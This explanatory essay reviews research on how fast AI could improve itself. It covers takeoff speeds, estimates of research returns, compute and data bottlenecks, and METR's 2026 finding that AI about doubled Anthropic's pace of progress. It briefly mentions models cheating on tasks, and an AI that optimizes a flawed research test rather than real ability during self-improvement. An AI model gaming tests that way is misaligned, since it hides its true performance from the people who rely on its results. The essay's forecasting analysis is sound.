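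The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to keep accelerating. Software researchers may run out of good ideas. Robots that can build robots and factories depend less on new ideas, because twice as many of them can build roughly twice as much, and better designs would increase their output further. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 90% with all three loops running together.

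So a takeoff might be fast for a while and then slow. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until better chips and new factories allow further progress. In another, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in the other two loops. They also describe a gradual version with no software explosion, in which progress starts at the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up as industry expands.

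### What a slow takeoff would look like

Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy rather than AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy currently grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth in the world economy's history.

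Christiano expects a slow takeoff because AI that can transform the world in a year should come after AI that is somewhat worse. The earlier AI would still be extremely valuable, and people would already be using it everywhere. But he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

There are good reasons to doubt that the economy would give this much warning. AI might become excellent at AI research while remaining mediocre at most other jobs. Near-human ability may also have little economic value, since chimpanzees are very similar to humans but contribute almost nothing to the economy. An AI company could therefore take three years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence with little effect on world output. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test but moderate in Bostrom's classification, because the two measure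 different things.

80,000 Hours divides people who expect an acceleration into two camps. One expects a software-driven intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other, which includes more economists, expects change to speed up over 5 to 20 years as chip production and robots expand. Growth would still be fast in the slower scenario. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI which found that general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make output grow by about 30% a year, doubling the economy in a little over two and a half years.

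*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason research itself might take years. Liang models a project as a long series of decisions. AI makes the routine ones, but a fixed share are new enough to need human judgment, and people also have to check the AI's work. A better AI needs less human help per decision, but doubling the size of the project still doubles the help needed. In simulations where 30% of decisions were new, a much more capable AI cut human effort by more than half, but that effort still grew in proportion to the size of the project. Liang uses the model to explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years rather than into months.

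Most of this follows from the assumption that AI always leaves a fixed share of decisions to people. If AI could make all the decisions and reliably check its own work, human effort in the model would no longer grow with the project. Liang's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the process to take years while humans still do part of the research, but it is much weaker once they stop doing any.

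### What would have to change for hours to be possible

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that AI progress could in theory speed up to about 100 times the recent pace, with the effective computing power behind AI (chips and software efficiency combined) doubling every day or so. They don't predict this, but they don't rule it out. Companies can implement and test some improvements to an already trained model within a day, and some of these have helped as much as 5 to 30 times more computing power would. Fruit flies, which have tiny brains, can double their numbers in days, which shows that a physical system can copy its own computing hardware that quickly. But even at 100 times the recent pace, five years of progress would take 18 days. A takeoff lasting hours would require either even faster progress or a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence much smaller than five years of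 progress at the recent pace.

The training run is a more immediate obstacle. If a takeoff needed ten rounds of improvement and had to finish in a day, each round could last only 2.4 hours, about 1/900 the length of a three-month training run. Better software could in principle close this gap. After ten doublings of training efficiency, a company could repeat today's three-month run in about two hours on the same chips. But that would only reproduce today's system, and a better one would take longer to train. By Chan and colleagues' arithmetic, the ten doublings would also take almost a year and a half. Rounds that last hours are easiest to imagine near the end of a takeoff that has already lasted much longer.

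AI could avoid the wait if it could improve enormously without a new training run. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a scenario something like this, in which an AI reads and rewrites its own code. Today's models consist of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to edit them by hand to make a model smarter. AI can quickly rewrite the software around a model, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. A system that got much better at research by learning as it worked would remove most of the need to wait for a new training run.

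The remaining possibility is a single leap, in which one discovery or unusually successful training run takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. The run would still take months, but the company might not realise what it had until the end, and to everyone else the change would seem to happen overnight. Ord's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to growth over many rounds and this leap would need only one.

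## What could slow the process or stop it?

Unless superintelligence arrives in a single leap, AI has to go through many rounds of improvement. Each round needs new ideas, computing power to test them, data, and people or AI systems that can do every part of the work. A shortage of any of these could slow the process or end the acceleration.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. They found that it took more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

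AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

But in an intelligence explosion, the supply of AI researchers would also grow. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, the supply would grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI research. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared the growth in effort with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals extend well below 1 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and for reinforcement learning,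 which trains AI through rewards (0.38 to 2.71). Tadepalli also lists a 2024 estimate of only 0.83 for computer chess.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate for software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

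The estimates could be too high because AI companies were buying far more computing power during the same years. Some software ideas bring large gains only when there is a lot of computing power. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues point out that an estimate of r may therefore attribute progress to researchers when it depended on more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

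Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. It divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. With their figures for continuous annual growth, the calculation is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 is the growth rate of efficiency, 1.3 is the growth rate of computing spending, and 0.85 is the growth rate of staff. The weights assume that computing accounts for about two thirds of the cost of research. This method leaves out research from outside OpenAI that the company learned from. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

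Tadepalli reached the estimate of 1.07 by dividing growth in the efficiency of running AI (0.92) by growth in staff (0.86). Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, and this affects the model's results more than anything else in it. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

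So the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. Using any of these values for an explosion driven by software alone is also a problem, because researchers and computing power grew together in the past, but in this scenario only the number of researchers grows. Under one common assumption about how the two combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that r has to be cut to about a third of its estimated value. That lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6 and brings all the others below 1 too.

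### Computing power for experiments

A shortage of chips could slow the process by limiting how many experiments AI researchers can run. How much it does so depends on how well extra researchers can make up for the missing experiments. They might get the same results from fewer tests by working more carefully. But if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

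*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and research labour from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, research needs both, and a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

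They got opposite answers depending on what they assumed researchers need. The elasticity was 2.58 if researchers need computing power as such, and −0.10 if they need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

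The answer flips because the two assumptions imply opposite changes in the price of an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs come to use a hundred times more of it. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, while one that has to keep pace with the largest runs costs ten times as much.

Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing rather than wages. Computing power had become cheaper, so they may have been using it in place of labour. But experiments near the size of the largest runs had become more expensive, even relative to wages. If the companies wanted those experiments, the growing share spent on computing suggests they had no good substitute for them.

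The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They didn't know how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed a lot over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

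Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one full run. But a fixed number of chips can still run only so many experiments, even small ones. To get around that limit permanently, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from less computing power.

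Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get faster as AI improves. This reply is good if experiments can stay the same size, but weak if they have to grow with the leading models. A company that uses its efficiency gains to train a stronger model would then need larger experiments to improve it.

Software progress might speed up greatly even if computing power were strictly limited. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting a decade of progress into four months.

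The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to the elasticity, s. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the formula gives a maximum of 2^(s/(1−s)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | about 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

These limits also assume that companies have a sensible balance of researchers and chips. The formula would give the same maximum speed-up for a company with today's computing power but only one, very slow researcher, even though hiring the researchers that companies have today might speed it up by more than that. If computing power has grown much faster than staff in recent years, real companies may also be short of researchers, and AI could speed them up by more than the limits in the table.

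Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They also want to test whether ideas that work in small models keep working in larger ones, but only a few companies can afford tests at the largest scale.

### Data and feedback from the world

Language models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues say the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can also learn from expert demonstrations, but people may not be able to show a superhuman system how to do better.

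In mathematics and coding, AI can produce its own training data. A model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. AI research has some of the same advantages, because a system can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, an AI may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results may still be ambiguous. Coding ability could therefore keep rising rapidly while progress in biology depends on the pace of laboratory work.

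Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this difference. In the simulation, an agent chooses hypotheses to test. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the research equation.) If r now stands for the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the agent makes a productive choice with probability:

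β + (1 − β)r

Suppose a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent finds productive hypotheses about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two values of β. Greater intelligence also doesn't shorten each test. Even an agent that always picked productive hypotheses needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical version of the simulation, where a test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital version, where a test took one.

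In this model, intelligence can't shorten a test, so the result is less surprising than it looks. A real AI scientist might design a quicker test, run a thousand tests in parallel, or replace some with computer simulations. But some delays would be hard to avoid. Observing a drug's ten-year effects takes ten years, although a good enough theory might predict them sooner.

Fast feedback can also be misleading. Today's models sometimes cheat on tasks, and models that score well on tests don't always make people more productive. An AI that used a flawed test of research ability to guide its self-improvement might get better at the test without getting much better at research.

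### Tasks that AI can't do

Economists call the tasks that slow down everything else "weak links". As machines make other tasks almost free, the weak links determine how much people can produce. Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, has used this argument to explain why automation may not make economic growth explode. Similarly, if AI wrote research code instantly but people still had to choose which experiments to run, those choices would soon take up most of the research time.

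How much this matters depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the tenfold limit on output at 90% automation becomes a hundredfold limit at 99% and a thousandfold limit at 99.9%.

To estimate how fast that happens, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. That time doubled about every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. From this trend and the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Only part of the trend counts towards a software explosion, because more than half of it came from greater computing power. Even so, the human share shrinks fast enough in 85% of the simulations.

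This calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. Some short tasks, such as deciding in five minutes which of two research programmes should get the company's chips, may be harder than long ones. If AI stayed bad at those decisions, its progress on longer coding tasks would make automation look closer than it was.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied bottlenecks in an economy where research in one field helps other fields. Better software speeds up hardware research, for example, and better hardware speeds up software research. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields led to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks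 didn't change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

So weak links don't make an explosion impossible. But the simulation's result depends on an assumption about the speed of automation, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest. The money loop also takes time, because companies have to earn the extra income and spend it on new equipment.

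### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these obstacles in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In his view, such growth would be so extraordinary that defenders of the claim need very strong evidence, and he doesn't think they have it.

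His demand for strong evidence is reasonable, but growth has accelerated before. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of the human population and economy rose substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the size of the population. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn supported more people. AI researchers would create a similar loop if their work made it possible to run more of them, although the human loop ran for a very long time before growth became fast.

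Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. This is a strong point against anyone who assumes, as Good did, that a machine able to design a better machine must cause an explosion. It is weaker against the recent models, which include diminishing returns and in which an explosion depends on whether the growing number of AI researchers outweighs them.

He also points to physical limits on computer hardware and to bottlenecks, since a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. Hardware limits matter less for an explosion driven by software, which needs no new chips. But the bottleneck argument still applies, because AI would have to test all its new software on the chips it already has.

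Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but this has improved performance in areas such as chess at only a roughly steady rate. If each step in intelligence needs many times more resources than the last, even a rapid rise in efficiency might make AI only modestly smarter.

This is a serious objection to models that treat a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of research ability. Ho and Whitfill make the related point that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective computing power, which would lower r. But they also think a small gain in intelligence might help research far more than a large number of extra researchers would. Steady progress on a scale can have dramatic practical effects, as when a steady rise in chess ratings turned programs that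 lost to amateurs into programs that no human can beat.

Thorstad's criticism applies especially to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an explosion, which assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad is right that this assumption needs evidence. The estimates of r are the closest available evidence, and they don't clearly support either side.

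### Has any system kept improving itself?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi argued in late 2025 that no system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". By his account, every experiment designed to produce it brought modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. He also wrote that people had come up with every major change in AI design from 2023 to 2025.

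Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automating AI research hadn't reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although they thought newer systems were probably getting close. Even the best systems still fail at some research tasks and need people to step in.

But AI now does much more of the work than it did when El Louadi wrote. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have looser standards than main conferences. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. These examples show that AI can do substantial parts of the research, but they don't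 show that each system improves its successor by more than the previous system did.

El Louadi also pointed to rising costs. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2021 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns in AI research, because scores can't go above 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. METR's measure of task length has no such limit, and it doubled faster after 2023 than over the full period since 2019. Larger budgets rather than self-improvement could explain that, but it still counts against his claim that progress showed no sign of speeding up.

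No intelligence explosion has happened in the decades since Good's paper, but this is weak evidence either way, because one was never likely while people did nearly all the research. The coming years will be a better test, because if AI takes over most research and progress still doesn't accelerate, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### Where an explosion might level off

An intelligence explosion would have to end, because computation and physics limit how good software can get. As AI approaches those limits, r falls below 1 and progress slows. Nobody knows how far away the limits are.

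Early growth would reveal very little about them. Ord gives the standard equation for growth with a ceiling:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the AI's ability, k is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When ability is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows 99% as fast as it would with no ceiling. At 10%, it still grows 90% as fast. The slowdown becomes obvious only when ability is a substantial fraction of the ceiling, so people watching the curve could easily mistake a low ceiling for a high one until AI was close to it.

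The limit on how much software can improve also affects how fast progress can become. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of progress is proportional to A^0.39, where A is how many times better software is than today's. If software on today's chips could improve only a hundredfold, the pace would reach at most about six times today's. If it could improve a millionfold, the pace could exceed 200 times today's. Both figures leave out the slowdown as software nears its limit and every other bottleneck.

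A shortage of computing power for experiments would limit how fast AI improved but not how capable it could become, so AI could keep improving at several times the old pace for years. If r were below 1 from the start, a burst of progress would gradually fade without hitting a ceiling.

AI could also level off in some fields long before others. It might reach the limits of what anyone can do in a well-defined digital task while its knowledge of biology still grew only as fast as laboratory work allowed. Extra intelligence might also stop being useful before AI ran out of ways to increase it. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best hypothesis finished only 2% to 12% faster than one that did so 90% of the time. Intelligence can help more in real research, because a scientist can invent a hypothesis nobody else had considered, but even the best hypothesis may need a slow experiment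 to confirm it.

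## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, where the nonprofit METR studied the question for 11 weeks in 2026. Whether this could grow into an intelligence explosion depends on three measures that people often confuse:

- How much of the research work AI does
- How much faster AI progress has become
- Whether the speed-up feeds itself

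AI could write nearly all of a company's code and barely speed up its progress if researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments. It could also double the pace of progress once and never raise it again.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes most of Anthropic's code, though engineers still direct and review the work. Each engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

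Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's figures. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

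A broader measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Rodriguez, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish while people supervise. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models.

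OpenAI describes what its AI can do instead of giving a share. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took the AI four to eight hours.

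Good engineering doesn't guarantee good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the original authors were good judges of the answers because they knew the questions well.

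METR found a similar weakness when it tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks they could complete kept growing exponentially where a program could check the answer.

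### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR's staff data on several stages of training, the computing power used in them, the test scores of unreleased models and its forecasts for future ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and credit for using them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

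The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models therefore improved about as much in one year as they had in the previous two.

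METR concluded from all its evidence that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team, but most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

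METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Some of METR's reasoning is public. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that these could have sustained it for a year. Rodriguez points out that the timing also fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that they mostly use Claude as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

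Most of the reasoning is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

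### Is the estimate right?

Tests with clear answers may exaggerate how much AI has improved, because AI companies can train their models most effectively on tasks that a program can grade. METR accepts this but, according to Rodriguez, points out that the tests can also miss real progress. Scores in mathematics haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This only partly answers the objection, because people can check answers in mathematics too, so it gives little evidence about whether AI has got better at choosing which experiments to run.

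Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that superintelligence is close, compares the tests with AI companies' own records of everyday work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts predicted. This is good evidence against treating test results as a measure of real work, but it doesn't directly contradict METR, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable records. Even an AI that can handle only short tasks might speed up research considerably if researchers use it all day.

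A company can also get a sudden jump in ability by putting an unusually large amount of computing power into one model, even if its total computing power grows at a steady rate. This could explain part of the rise. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Mythos Preview before METR's assessment, and suggested that later models might return to a slower pace. Toby Ord made a similar objection to METR's result. According to Rodriguez, Ord calculated that after allowing for the larger training run behind Mythos, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

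The best evidence against a single jump comes from the unreleased models. A single jump would raise the scores once and then leave them rising at the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) concedes that the public models alone could fit that pattern, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule it out. That seems too strong a conclusion from three models and a few months of data. Even so, Ord's figure is above 1, so his objection lowers the estimated acceleration but doesn't eliminate it.

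Lorica reports that the figure also falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of software progress appeared earlier, checked the result against public data. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on it but was convinced. But METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster.

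The objection about redactions is harder to answer. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. Readers have to trust METR about the rest. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and it criticised Anthropic's public account for understating what was happening. That makes bias less likely, but the team could still have misread the evidence, and METR itself admits that much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations.

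### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them 12 times as productive, but they mean something very different from METR's doubling. The 12 is an average from informal polls on the company's Slack about its best unreleased model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and an individual can get much faster without the whole company doing so.

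In April 2026, when the claimed speed-up was only fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined this as AI helping the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post called such a gain very unlikely.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much coding agents speed up research. Writing code is only part of research, so the overall speed-up is much smaller than eightfold. It was still more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

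In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but not on the assessment, starts from METR's doubling and works backwards in three steps.

1. AI capability depends on software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole increase. Suppose software used to provide half of the progress. To double the total, it has to improve three times as fast. If it used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
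2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is no greater than it would have been, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress. That makes it 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at about a factor of 10.

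This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give roughly 2.6 to 3.2 instead of 4 to 9. The method still explains how researchers could become many times faster while overall progress only doubled.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

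Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by following an improvement once round the loop, from software to models to research and back to software. In simplified notation, the acceleration sustains itself if:

r × p × q > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, as before. When models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI research becomes p percent more productive. When software becomes 1 percent more efficient, models gain q points. So a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of r × p × q percent. If that is more than 1 percent, each improvement produces a larger one.

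With Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of r and q, p has to be at least 15 for a self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that p has been only about 9 since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Dividing 9 by 15 gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. The 9 is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the researchers stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also think p has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

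A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. At a strength of 0.6, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the supply of human researchers and computing power keeps growing steadily, a loop of strength s therefore makes software progress 1/(1−s) times as fast in the long run as it would be with no loop.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace of software progress, compared with no loop |
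|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

METR's later finding is consistent with the result. By Cotra's reasoning, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. A loop with a strength of 0.6 to 0.67 would eventually produce that speedup. So the acceleration at Anthropic is about what we would expect if Cunningham and colleagues are right and the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

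But the finding doesn't confirm their result either. The table shows where the pace settles after a long time, while the acceleration has lasted only about a year. If the loop were stronger than 1, the pace would also double on its way to higher speeds. METR's estimate also doesn't show how large p is now, because a faster pace means that models have gained more points as well as helping researchers more.

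The clearest sign of a stronger feedback loop would be a speed-up that kept increasing while staff and computing power grew at the same rate as before. METR thinks the speed-up may be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Published estimates have risen. According to thezvi, Anthropic's documentation gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for its Opus 5.5 model and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 came about six weeks after the Opus figure. But Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku one because METR included newer unreleased models, so the rise in estimates reflects better data as well as any real change.

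METR also looked for a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a serious one. Its view changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion, the analysis for which Anthropic redacted.

Even a loop stronger than 1 might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already half as efficient as it could be, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts of training that AI helps with less. Results like Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code should therefore be read with caution, because such code is easy to test and may be the kind of work AI improves first.

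To properly measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, outsiders would need to know how fast each company's software is improving, how the company divides its research spending, and what share of its technical advances come from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this information. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.

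### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

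A company could cross this threshold without passing Cunningham and colleagues' test, because a moderately strong feedback loop can double the speed of AI development without sustaining itself.

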